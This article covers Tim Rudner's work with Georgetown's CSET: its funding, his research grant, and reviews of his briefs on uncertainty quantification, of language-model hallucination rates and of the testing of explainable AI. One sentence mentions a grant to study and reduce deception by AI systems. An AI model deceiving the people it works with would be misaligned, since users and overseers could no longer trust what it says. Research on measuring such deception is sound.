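# Tim G. J. Rudner's Work with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

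## What is CSET, and what has Rudner done there?

Tim G. J. Rudner is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. Since at least January 2022, he has also been a fellow of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. He has written seven publications with colleagues there, most of them short briefs that explain to policymakers why AI systems fail and how far anyone can rely on them. In 2024 he won a research grant from a programme that CSET runs.

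CSET, part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, opened in early 2019 to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and their consequences for national and international security. About two years later, it announced a grant agreement that took its total funding past $100 million. Its main intended audience is people who work on national security, and according to CSET's *Who We Are*, its staff aim to be their "trusted advisors". The staff testify before Congress, hold public events, talk to the press and send out a newsletter. Data scientists work alongside the policy analysts and maintain nearly 60 datasets on emerging technology.

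CSET's funding is philanthropic. Its *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker, as the only donor of $10 million or more. Google's charitable arm has given at least $1 million, and Microsoft and Scale AI have each given less than $200,000. CSET describes itself as nonpartisan and says it does not lobby for specific actions, though its authors may assess which actions would promote security. Its reports can include recommendations, and both of Rudner's 2025 reports do.

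A non-resident fellow contributes to an institution like this while holding a job elsewhere. CSET's profile of Rudner doesn't list duties, hours or pay, so the written work is the best guide to what the fellowship has involved. Rudner's first brief for CSET gives a fairly clear idea of what a policy centre might want from someone who works on machine learning. In it, Rudner and Helen Toner, then as now a senior figure at the centre, pointed out that engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but that nobody yet knows how to give a similar guarantee for modern machine learning.

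Machine learning is the part of AI in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The result is called a model. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the chance of retinal disease from a scan of a patient's eye. Its training data would be earlier scans labeled with the correct diagnoses, and during training a computer adjusts the model until its answers closely match those diagnoses. Deployment means using the model in a clinic on new patients whose diagnoses are not yet known. A model that does well in the laboratory can do badly in the clinic, for instance because the clinic has different scanning equipment. Most of Rudner's writing for CSET deals in some form with this gap between how models perform in development and in deployment.

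### The affiliation and its dates

CSET gives no start date for the fellowship in its profile of Rudner. The earliest dated evidence for the title is an archived team page from January 2022, on which CSET listed him as a "non-resident AI/ML Fellow" who worked on probabilistic machine learning, reinforcement learning and AI safety. Probabilistic machine learning builds models that use probabilities, and reinforcement learning trains models through trial, error and reward. Rudner and Toner were already working together by March 2021, when CSET published their first briefs.

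Rudner and Toner's brief of June 2024 gives Rudner's title as "non-resident AI/ML fellow" in its author note, while CSET's profile now has "AI Fellow". The difference probably doesn't reflect a change in the terms of the appointment. The OECD's *Tim Rudner* page, an undated biography from the time of the Oxford doctorate, already has "AI Fellow", and Rudner had left Oxford for New York University by June 2024. Both titles seem to have been in use for years.

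Rudner's CSET fellowship appears to be current. CSET's profile of him described it in the present tense in July 2026, as did his page on the Trinity College, Cambridge, website in September 2026. CSET's *Our Team* page listed several non-resident fellows but not Rudner in July 2026, though this is weak evidence that the fellowship had lapsed, since CSET keeps a separate page for affiliates.

Rudner began writing for CSET as a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, after an undergraduate degree in applied mathematics and economics at Yale and a master's in statistics at Oxford. He was an assistant professor and faculty fellow at New York University (NYU) when the June 2024 brief and both 2025 reports came out. The University of Toronto's *Tim G. J. Rudner* page now lists him as an assistant professor of statistical sciences. In May 2026 he received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research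 appointment, at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

Rudner is also chief scientist of Vijil, a company founded in 2023 that sells tools for making AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves rather than only answering questions) reliable and secure. He directs its research team. Rudner dates his appointment to October 2025, but Vijil announced it only on 29 April 2026, in words that suggest it had just happened. The earlier date is more credible because IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, had already named him among the company's leaders when it covered a funding round in November 2025. All seven of his CSET publications came out before he joined Vijil.

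### The seven publications

Rudner's CSET profile links to seven publications, five of which make up the "Key Concepts in AI Safety" series.

| Date | Publication | Rudner's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *Key Concepts in AI Safety: An Overview* | Helen Toner |
| March 2021 | *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Robustness and Adversarial Examples* | Helen Toner |
| March 2021 | *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Interpretability in Machine Learning* | Helen Toner |
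| December 2021 | *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* | Helen Toner |
| June 2024 | *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* | Helen Toner |
| February 2025 | *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* | Mina Narayanan, Christian Schoeberl |
| March or April 2025 | *AI for Military Decision-Making* | Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell |

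The last row has two dates because *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) is dated April on its cover and March on CSET's website.

With CSET, Rudner published four briefs within ten months of 2021, nothing for the next two and a half years, and then three more works in under a year. The later works moved away from introducing basic ideas. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner looked at how researchers check their own claims to have made AI systems understandable, and the military brief concerns software that helps commanders make decisions.

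All seven publications have at least two authors, which limits what anyone can say about Rudner's own part. The author note in the June 2024 brief gives each writer's job but not their share of the work. Rudner is listed first on all five "Key Concepts" briefs, which could mean that he led them, but the names are also in alphabetical order. On both 2025 reports he is listed last, and the order is not alphabetical. In machine learning papers the last author is often the senior researcher who supervised the project, while in policy reports it is more often whoever contributed least. CSET does not say which custom applies, if either.

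It is safest to credit the publications' arguments to all their authors together. Rudner may have supplied the technical content and his co-authors the policy expertise, but that is a guess. It fits the job titles, since CSET describes Narayanan as an analyst of AI standards and testing, and Probasco as a specialist in military uses of AI. However, Toner and Narayanan both work on technical subjects, and a co-author with a doctorate in computer science can have views about policy.

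The trade magazine EE Times covered the December 2021 brief, as CSET noted at the time. In May 2025, NYU's Center for Data Science promoted the military brief in a post that Rudner shared with his followers.

There is little sign of later CSET work by Rudner. The newest item on his profile is from 2025, and the profile mentions no events, testimony or briefings. CSET has continued to work on military AI without him. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), published in July, examines AI in military decision-making. Rudner may have done more than his listed publications suggest, since private briefings to officials would leave no public record.

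### The research grant of 2024

CSET has also funded Rudner's research. In June 2024 Rudner announced a $700,000 Foundational Research Grant to improve the trustworthiness of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. CSET lists Rudner, at NYU, as a grantee "for work on quantifying uncertainty in large language models" but doesn't give the amount, so the $700,000 figure is Rudner's own. Quantifying uncertainty means getting a model to estimate how likely its outputs are to be wrong, and a chatbot that could do this reliably would be easier to trust. The brief that Rudner and Toner published in June 2024 is also about quantifying uncertainty.

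CSET's own fellows and analysts do most of its research, but through Foundational Research Grants (FRG) it also pays outside technical teams to study questions that bear on the long-term national security implications of AI. FRG has funded Stanford engineers to study the outlook for reliable AI, the Center for AI Safety to work on measuring and reducing deception by AI systems, and the Python Software Foundation to improve the reporting of security incidents. Rudner is a fellow who helps write CSET's publications, and he has also been a grantee, running a technical project at a university with CSET funding.

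The programme was new in 2023, when it published CSET's *Call for research ideas* on "assurance", which means producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers have many ways to assure ordinary software, as well as autonomous machines that do one job in one kind of place, because they can test these thoroughly under stated assumptions. But people use a general-purpose chatbot as a tutor, a programmer or a personal assistant, and no tester can list in advance everything they will ask of it. CSET wanted to know how feasible assurance would be for such systems, and how soon suitable methods might arrive.

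CSET asked because officials need to know whether there is a clear path to using such systems where mistakes are dangerous, or whether they should assume that this will be unwise for the foreseeable future. Applicants could argue that the gap between small specialised systems and large general ones would persist, that modest extensions of existing techniques would close it, that closing it would take new approaches, or that it did not exist. One suggested topic was whether hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are an early problem that will pass as the technology matures or a fundamental weakness. CSET was less interested in research that only raised a score on an existing benchmark, unless the applicants tied it to an argument about general-purpose systems.

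Universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply for up to $750,000, to spend over 6 to 24 months and by December 2025 at the latest. Applicants sent in one or two pages by 1 August 2023. The more promising ones then discussed their ideas with the programme's leaders in one to three informal calls and submitted a four-to-six-page proposal by 24 October. Reviewers were to choose among the proposals by 5 December, judging them on relevance and on technical merit and feasibility.

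Rudner's grant probably came out of this call, but the public evidence does not confirm it. The sum is just under the ceiling, NYU was eligible, and a six-month gap between selection and announcement is normal for a university grant. The subject fits too, since a model's estimate of its own reliability is one kind of evidence about whether it is safe to use, and the call listed large language models as an area of interest. However, CSET does not say which call each grant came from, or that every grant has to start from a call. It has also closed a second call, on new options for releasing advanced models, though that looks like a worse fit for work on uncertainty.

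Helen Toner directs FRG and co-wrote six of Rudner's seven CSET publications. In June 2024 she was CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants; she has since become its executive director. How CSET decided on this grant is not public. The 2023 call left the final selection to unnamed "reviewers".

The conflict-of-interest rule in CSET's published *Funding Policy* requires employees to tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships or material interests that may overlap with their work. CSET records these disclosures in an internal register and reviews them twice a year and whenever a new project starts. If it sees a real or apparent conflict, it can take steps such as adding a disclosure to a report or removing the person from the project. Georgetown's policy on financial conflicts also applies. It requires faculty and staff to disclose significant financial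 interests related to their university duties, including those of family members. Neither CSET's rule nor its account of FRG has a specific provision for grants to CSET's own fellows, and the rule applies to "employees", which may or may not include a fellow employed elsewhere. Because the register is internal, outsiders cannot see what anyone disclosed in this case or whether anyone stepped aside.

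### Policy work elsewhere

Rudner also has connections to policy outside CSET. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists him as a member of two expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on AI risk and accountability. He has been a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society since September 2025, and he is affiliated with the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society.

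The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tim G. J. Rudner* page lists him as a research affiliate, and he has also co-written a paper for the initiative. The paper (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. Rudner is eighth of 29 authors, so it is much harder to tell who contributed what than it is with his CSET work.

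## How do Rudner and Toner explain machine learning reliability to policymakers?

The June 2024 brief on uncertainty is the fullest example of how Rudner and Toner explain machine learning reliability to policymakers, but the "Key Concepts" series began with an overview of AI safety. On CSET's page for the overview, they sort problems into robustness (a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings), assurance (its operators can easily analyse and understand it) and specification (it behaves as its designers intended). Assurance has a narrower meaning here than in CSET's 2023 grant call, where it covers any evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Rudner and Toner worry about all three because, without a guarantee like that for aircraft control systems, a machine learning system may always meet an unforeseen situation and fail.

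The 2024 brief opens with a mistake that anyone can recognise. When a user asked ChatGPT for the fastest marine mammal, it answered the peregrine falcon, then the sailfish, then the falcon again, although it was good at finding bugs in code. Rudner and Toner then describe the remedy in everyday words, as systems that "know what they don't know". A chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer, and a self-driving car could sound an alarm when it meets a situation it can't handle. They introduce the technical name, uncertainty quantification, only after these examples. Most of the remaining pages explain why this is difficult and the limits of each known method.

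This order suits busy officials, who can stop after a page and still understand the problem and the aim. The catchphrase is a little misleading, though, because a model produces a number without any awareness of its own ignorance. It is difficult to tell whether that number is reliable.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Rudner and Toner explain it with their example of the retinal disease model. If the model gives some scans a 50% chance of disease, half of those scans should come from diseased eyes, and if it gives others an 80% chance, 80% of those should. These numbers would help a doctor, who would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, even though "healthy" is the more likely diagnosis for both.

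Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second, and each bin holds half of the predictions, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Rudner and Toner mention this measure only in an endnote and instead use three small charts to show an under-confident, a well-calibrated and an over-confident model.

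However, a calibrated model can still be useless. In the data behind the retinal example, about a fifth of the scans show sight-threatening disease. A model that ignored the scans and gave every patient a 20% chance of such disease would be almost perfectly calibrated. It would also be right about 80% of the time if doctors took any figure below 50% to mean "healthy". But it would lack discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Rudner and his co-authors point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova et al., 2026) that neither property implies the other. The 2024 brief asks for a model that can indicate when it is more likely to be wrong, which would rule out the useless one, but it calls this behaviour calibration. A policymaker could therefore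 conclude that a good calibration score is enough.

### Distribution shift

A model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay well calibrated outside it. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained in San Francisco and then used in Boston in winter, where it encounters snow. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Engineers who know that the car is going to Boston can prepare it for snow fairly easily. Changes that nobody anticipated are harder to handle, because nobody can test in advance whether the model's confidence will drop when it should.

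The endnote for the retinal example cites Rudner's own research, a study listed under "Neil Band et al." Rudner is the second of its nine authors and is credited as contributing equally with Band. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), Band, Rudner and colleagues trained models on 35,126 scans from a US collection and tested them on 2,929 scans from India, which came from different patients and equipment. They then simulated a clinic that refers the scans with the most uncertain predictions to a specialist and relies on the model for the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are any good, the model should do better on the scans that remain.

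On new US scans, a standard neural network's accuracy rose from 88.6% with no referrals to 96.5% when a specialist took the 70% of scans the model was most uncertain about. On the Indian scans, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.2% to 85.4%. The probability that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one also fell on the Indian scans, from 92.2% to 55.4%, which is close to chance. Only two of the twelve methods compared improved on this measure with referrals. Before any referrals, the models had scored higher on it in India than in the US, so a hospital that checked only that score might have concluded that they were safe to use.

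Rudner and Toner left these results out, which is a little surprising because they are stronger evidence for caution than an imagined car in the snow. They mention that a classifier may fail in a hospital with different equipment, but they present this only as a possibility, although one of them had measured it. The results also qualify their more hopeful claim that methods designed to improve uncertainty estimates succeed "in most settings". Every such method beat the standard network on the Indian scans once the specialist had taken 70% of them, but most were still unreliable.

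### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of the above"

Most classifiers produce scores that look like confidence. Rudner and Toner describe a model that reads handwritten zip codes by giving each of the ten digits a score. The scores must add up to one, so if a squashed bug covers the digit, the model still has to divide its whole score among the ten digits. Developers could add an eleventh option for "none of the above", but to train the model to use it consistently, they would need examples of everything that isn't a digit.

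Rudner and Toner also argue that training aims at accurate outputs, not calibrated probabilities, so there is no particular reason to trust a score of 99.9% more than one of 95%. That is too strong, because in the retinal study the standard network's scores alone were enough to identify many of its mistakes on US scans, which were familiar data. Under distribution shift, the scores lost most of the information they had provided about errors.

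In the endnote to this argument, Rudner and Toner mistakenly write that developers train models to achieve a "high cross-entropy" between the correct labels and the predicted probabilities, when it should be low. Cross-entropy is a penalty, equal for each example to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 90% gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 1% gets about 4.6. Training pushes the average penalty down, and Lamb and colleagues treat it as something to minimise. They also note that it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the lowest penalty on average by reporting the true probabilities. Ordinary training therefore rewards calibration, at least on the training data. The error is probably a slip, since Rudner and Toner go on to explain correctly that this kind of training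 discourages confident mistakes.

### Four methods and their guarantees

Rudner and Toner sort the remedies into four groups, and tell readers who don't want the technical detail that they can skip this part.

Deterministic methods train a single model to express high uncertainty on some inputs. Researchers might train it on one dataset, then show it a different one and reward it for expressing high uncertainty there. The model can then work very well on the kinds of unfamiliar data the researchers included, but there is no guarantee for other kinds. For example, a model trained to express uncertainty about blurred scans may still make wrong predictions with high confidence on scans from a new machine.

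Ensembles combine several models that start from different random settings. The average of their predictions is the answer, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. If three models predict a 78%, 80% and 82% chance of disease, the uncertainty is low, while predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% would mean that something is wrong. Separately trained models tend to agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on strange ones. This often works well in practice, though training several models is expensive. But the models aren't guaranteed to disagree on strange inputs, and if they all make the same mistake, the ensemble will look certain. Rudner and Toner advise against relying on ensembles where users must be able to trust that the system will flag its likely failures.

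Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Rudner and Toner's example is a forecast of the day's highest temperature, given as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure. A range of 82–88°F expresses more uncertainty than one of 83–85°F. They don't explain how to calculate the range. In the basic method, a forecaster tests the model on past days that it was not trained on, finds the margin of error that would have covered 95% of them, and puts that margin around the next forecast. The guarantee holds on average over many forecasts, so the ranges could be too narrow on stormy days and too wide on calm ones. It also requires that new data come from the same process as the old. Rudner and Toner warn that distribution shift would violate this condition in every application they use as an example, often without anyone noticing.

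Bayesian inference gives each of a neural network's internal parameters a range of possible values with probabilities attached, and updates those probabilities as data come in. When the data leave many values plausible, the model's predictions vary and its uncertainty is high. Rudner and Toner write that this method is "guaranteed to provide an accurate representation of a model's predictive uncertainty", but that nobody can do the exact calculation for a modern neural network, so researchers have to use approximations that don't carry the same guarantee.

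The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, even when the calculation is exact. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which sets out how likely each possibility was before the data came in, and from a model of how the data arise. If either is badly wrong, the answer can be wrong too. For example, someone who assumes that a die is either fair or loaded towards six will never conclude that it is loaded towards one, however many ones come up. Rudner and Toner mention both the prior and the model in an endnote but do not say that the guarantee depends on them. Their wording is defensible because they promise only an accurate account of the *model's* uncertainty, but few policymakers will notice that this differs from an account of how often the model will be wrong.

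CSET also published a one-page summary of the brief, *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*. It gives each method one sentence and keeps the main warning about conformal prediction, that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in the real world. It describes Bayesian inference only as difficult to use for most large neural networks, and omits that the workable versions come without the guarantee.

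In the full brief, Rudner and Toner write that developers can add methods for estimating uncertainty to existing systems as an extra layer of safety. The people who use those systems need to understand the estimates, which depends partly on how the estimates are displayed and how the users are trained. Rudner and Toner cite research on how drivers of electric cars respond to uncertainty about their remaining range, and on how bus apps can show uncertain arrival times. They warn that uncertainty estimates can themselves create false confidence. They do not recommend a particular policy.

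### Language models since the brief

In 2024, Rudner and Toner expected research on uncertainty to play "a crucial role" in making large language models safer and more reliable in the near future, but not to solve the problem perfectly. They pointed to a difficulty specific to language. A language model predicts text piece by piece, so it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs, even though both correctly answer a question about the capital of France. Rudner has since worked on this and related problems. In all three papers described here, he acknowledges support from CSET's Foundational Research Grants programme, which provided the 2024 grant.

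Lamb and colleagues dealt with the Paris problem by sampling ten answers to each question and using another model to group those with the same meaning. If seven of the ten mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70% by their simplest measure. They then adjusted the temperature, a number that controls how evenly a language model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. Earlier researchers had fixed it at 0.5 or 1, while Lamb and colleagues chose the value that best fitted a set of calibration questions.

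They tested this on three small language models and three sets of factual questions. One test measured how often the method ranked a right answer as more certain than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, on questions about a supplied passage, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.57 at a fixed temperature of 1 and 0.67 at 0.5. On trivia questions the gain was smaller, from 0.83 with the better fixed temperature to 0.85. The technique takes little compute and mostly beat more complicated ones. But the calibration questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so these results don't show how well it would work under distribution shift.

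A chatbot also has to put its uncertainty into words. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used questions from ten datasets to compare how firmly 16 models worded their claims with how consistently they made the same claims in 20 further answers. A perfect match would score 1, while a claim worded with complete certainty but supported by only half of the further answers would score 0.5. When not told to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about what random wording would score, or worse. They often sounded sure of claims that they contradicted when asked again.

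Liu and colleagues then wrote instructions that describe a model as good at judging its own confidence and give examples of hedged language. These instructions raised scores by up to 61%. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request to express uncertainty. However, the scores measure how candidly a model expresses its confidence rather than how accurate it is, so a model that gives the same false answer every time would get full marks for stating it firmly.

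In *Embedding Trust*, Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025) tested a method for predicting factual errors in longer texts. They collected about 65,450 long answers from three models and measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning. More disagreement went with more factual errors, and the measure predicted errors better than the existing methods they compared it with. It was also about 170 times faster than a leading rival. But they acknowledge that it is uninformative when a model repeats the same false claim in every answer. Rudner and Toner had identified the same flaw in ensembles, where agreement can give a false impression of confidence.

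All three papers used fairly small or older models, but Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, has tested the leading commercial ones. Its AA-Omniscience test, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without search or other tools. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In late October 2026, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

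Models that answer more questions correctly don't always guess less on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly, compared with 48% for Argon, but also guessed more. Argon's 4% rate of guessing suggests that developers can reduce guessing a lot if they make it a priority. The change since the brief is harder to measure because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy, so older scores aren't directly comparable. The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration. A model that rarely guesses is easier to trust, but its users still don't learn how likely any particular answer is to be right.

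## What did the 2025 report on explainable AI find?

Governments often ask for AI systems to be "explainable" or "interpretable", which broadly means that people can understand how a system works or why it produced a particular output. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* points out that it is unclear how anyone tests for these qualities in practice. Narayanan and colleagues looked at how researchers test for them, and found that researchers check whether a system matches its specification much more often than whether it works as intended in the real world.

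Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain clearly the main parameters of the systems that recommend content to users, according to the DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*. An official could check a platform's explanation against its software, or could ask a sample of users what they understood from it, since users might misunderstand an explanation that matches the software.

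The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed four principles for explainable AI, though it accepts that some systems may not need explanations. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue that a cautious reading of EU and US policy makes explainability a central requirement, even though it remains technically hard to achieve. Rudner had already written about the subject for CSET in 2021, when he and Toner presented interpretability as a means to assurance.

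### What the review covered

Narayanan and colleagues reviewed research papers on recommendation systems, which predict what a person will want to watch, buy or read. These systems often come with explanations, such as a note that a film resembles one the viewer has seen. The team examined how researchers describe explainability and interpretability, and how they evaluate their claims to have achieved them.

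Narayanan and colleagues give two reasons for studying papers instead of developers' own tests. Information about developers' tests isn't always public, and researchers' methods can guide the tests that developers adopt. The second reason is an assumption, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far research practice influences developers.

### Two words without settled meanings

The papers described explainability and interpretability in varying ways and did not clearly distinguish between them. Narayanan and colleagues sorted the descriptions into four kinds. Some relied on other principles, some focused on the system's technical implementation, some gave the purpose as providing a rationale for recommendations, and some set out the system's intended outcomes.

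If a film service ranked films by a short formula that any engineer could read, it might meet a technical description of explainability. It could still fail another description, because a viewer who never saw the formula would have no rationale for the recommendation.

Other writers have tried to distinguish the two words, but they do so in different ways. In a report on the psychology of the two terms, NIST ties explanations to how a system is implemented and interpretations to what its output means in context. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, cite a different distinction by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She uses "explainable" for an account added afterwards to a model too opaque to follow, and "interpretable" for a model whose design is grounded in expert understanding of the subject. The film service's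 short formula might make it interpretable in Rudin's sense, but a description of that formula would be an explanation in NIST's sense.

Different readers could therefore take a law requiring "interpretable" AI to mean quite different things. *Explainable AI Policy* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, similarly concludes that the cluster of related terms confuses policy initiatives.

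### Five kinds of evaluation

Narayanan and colleagues identified five ways researchers evaluate their claims. The shares below come from *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025), a news article for the AI auditing firm BABL AI. Werner gives no share for parameter tuning. The middle column shows what each approach might involve for a film service.

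| Approach | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case study | Researchers pick a few recommendations and discuss whether the explanations make sense | 88% |
| Comparative evaluation | They score the system against rival systems on the same data | 63% |
| Parameter tuning | They change the system's settings and measure the effect | – |
| Survey | They ask people what they think of the explanations | 19% |
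| Operational evaluation | They try the explanations on viewers who are really choosing films | 4% |

CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"* notes that the shares add up to more than 100% because researchers combined approaches. According to Werner, case studies and comparative evaluations mainly assess whether a system functions as designed, while surveys and operational evaluations measure how well explanations help users make decisions. Between 19% and 23% of papers used a survey or an operational evaluation, depending on how many used both, so roughly four in five used neither.

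Even that may be generous, because researchers can survey people about whether they like an explanation without finding out whether it helps them. Case studies have a different weakness, because researchers usually choose their own examples and can pick the ones that look best.

The imbalance may partly reflect a division of labour. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein observed in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* that researchers who develop new methods and those who study the effects on users evaluate different aspects of explanations. Someone who invents a method may reasonably leave the user testing to a colleague with the right training, but that testing may never happen, and other people may call the method explainable without it.

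### System correctness and system effectiveness

Narayanan and colleagues call the first kind of test an evaluation of system correctness, which checks whether researchers built the system to their own specifications. Evaluations of system effectiveness check whether the system works as intended in the real world.

Suppose a film service's specification requires every explanation to name the factor that raised the film's score the most. The service recommends a war film, mainly because people with similar viewing histories watched it, and displays "Popular with viewers like you". To test correctness, engineers could remove each factor from the calculation in turn and check whether removing the named one lowers the score the most. If it does for 990 out of 1,000 recommendations, 99% of the explanations meet the specification.

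To test effectiveness, the engineers could show explanations to half the viewers, let everyone choose a film, and ask them to rate their enjoyment out of 5. If both halves give an average of 3.4, the explanations haven't helped viewers choose better on average. The explanations correctly described why a film scored highly but left out that it was long and violent, which might have been more useful to know.

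An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. "Because you like slow war films" might help a viewer choose well even if the system ignored pace and subject. The viewer might not mind, but a regulator who suspected the service of favouring its own films would need the real reason. A military commander who asked a language model to justify its advice would need an explanation that was both true and useful. Neither kind of test can replace the other, and Narayanan and colleagues are right to treat them as important for different purposes.

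Effectiveness is harder to define than this example suggests, because "as intended" depends on whose intentions count. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims an explanation can serve, including trust, persuasiveness, and helping users make good decisions. They warn that these aims can be incompatible, so evaluators have to say which one they are testing. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) reserves the word "effectiveness" for helping users decide more accurately or faster, and treats persuasiveness as more of a concern for the businesses that provide the recommendations. An explanation that persuaded people to watch films they then disliked would fail on this narrower definition, though it might still be working as the film service intended.

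### Is the rest of the field any different?

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence technology research centre, examined a much larger body of research to find out how many papers on explainable AI include tests of their explanations on people. Working with a librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic literature, for terms such as "explainable AI". After excluding review articles, workshop papers and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers. A second search, for phrases such as "user feedback" and "human evaluation", narrowed these to 253.

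Three people then scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest included a test of the method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 40%, or perhaps 30% if they were pessimistic.

Many of the 128 tests were weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 papers didn't report how many people took part, and that in many the participants were students, although the intended users of such systems may be doctors or pilots. Some relied on two or three experts. In many papers, the researchers only asked people whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one.

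However, the 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The second search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before "test", "evaluation", "feedback", "interview" and a few others, but not "study". It would have excluded a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", a very common name for this kind of test, before anyone read it. Bernstein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 124 papers that evaluated explanations of recommendation systems in user studies. Some may be too old for the Lincoln Laboratory search or may not use its terms. Even so, it is hard to believe that research on recommendation systems alone has produced nearly as many user tests as the whole field.

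Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search criteria could be wrong, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The true error may be more than tenfold. They cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five papers evaluated their methods with users and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. One in five is close to the 19% of recommendation papers with surveys, and both figures come from reviews narrower than a keyword search of the whole field. One in five is probably a better estimate than "fewer than 1%", at least for prominent research. Even at that rate, most researchers who claim to have made AI explainable don't check with the people who are supposed to understand it.

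### From the evidence to the advice

Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to invest in standards for AI safety evaluations and to support a workforce that can judge how well those evaluations work in different contexts. They argue that if researchers understand and measure explainability differently, policies that call for it may not be effective. For example, two companies could both claim to comply while using their own definitions and tests. A common standard would make their claims comparable, and trained staff could tell whether a test was suitable for the system. According to Werner, the report also stresses the need for stronger regulatory oversight, which goes further than CSET's own summaries.

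The confusion over terms is a fairly good reason to set standards. But because effectiveness tests are scarce, a standard based on current research practice could simply require correctness tests. Officials who want people to understand AI systems would need a more specific standard that states who must understand what and requires a test with those people.

Writing one standard for every use is also difficult. In 2025, specialists in evaluating explainable AI met for a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They wanted standardised metrics but stressed that the right criteria depend on context, and they considered cases from fields including healthcare and hiring. Someone has to decide which test fits which case, and this is the best argument for a skilled workforce. The review offers little direct evidence for that part of the advice, because research papers can't show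 how many officials can already assess an evaluation.

Narayanan and colleagues say that more work is needed to find out whether their results apply beyond recommendation systems. The Lincoln Laboratory review, despite its undercount, makes this less of a worry for explainability. But Narayanan and colleagues' advice covers AI safety evaluations in general, and neither review looked at how researchers test for other properties, such as robustness. The retinal study, in which most methods became unreliable on unfamiliar scans, gives some reason to expect similar problems in robustness testing, but it is only one example.

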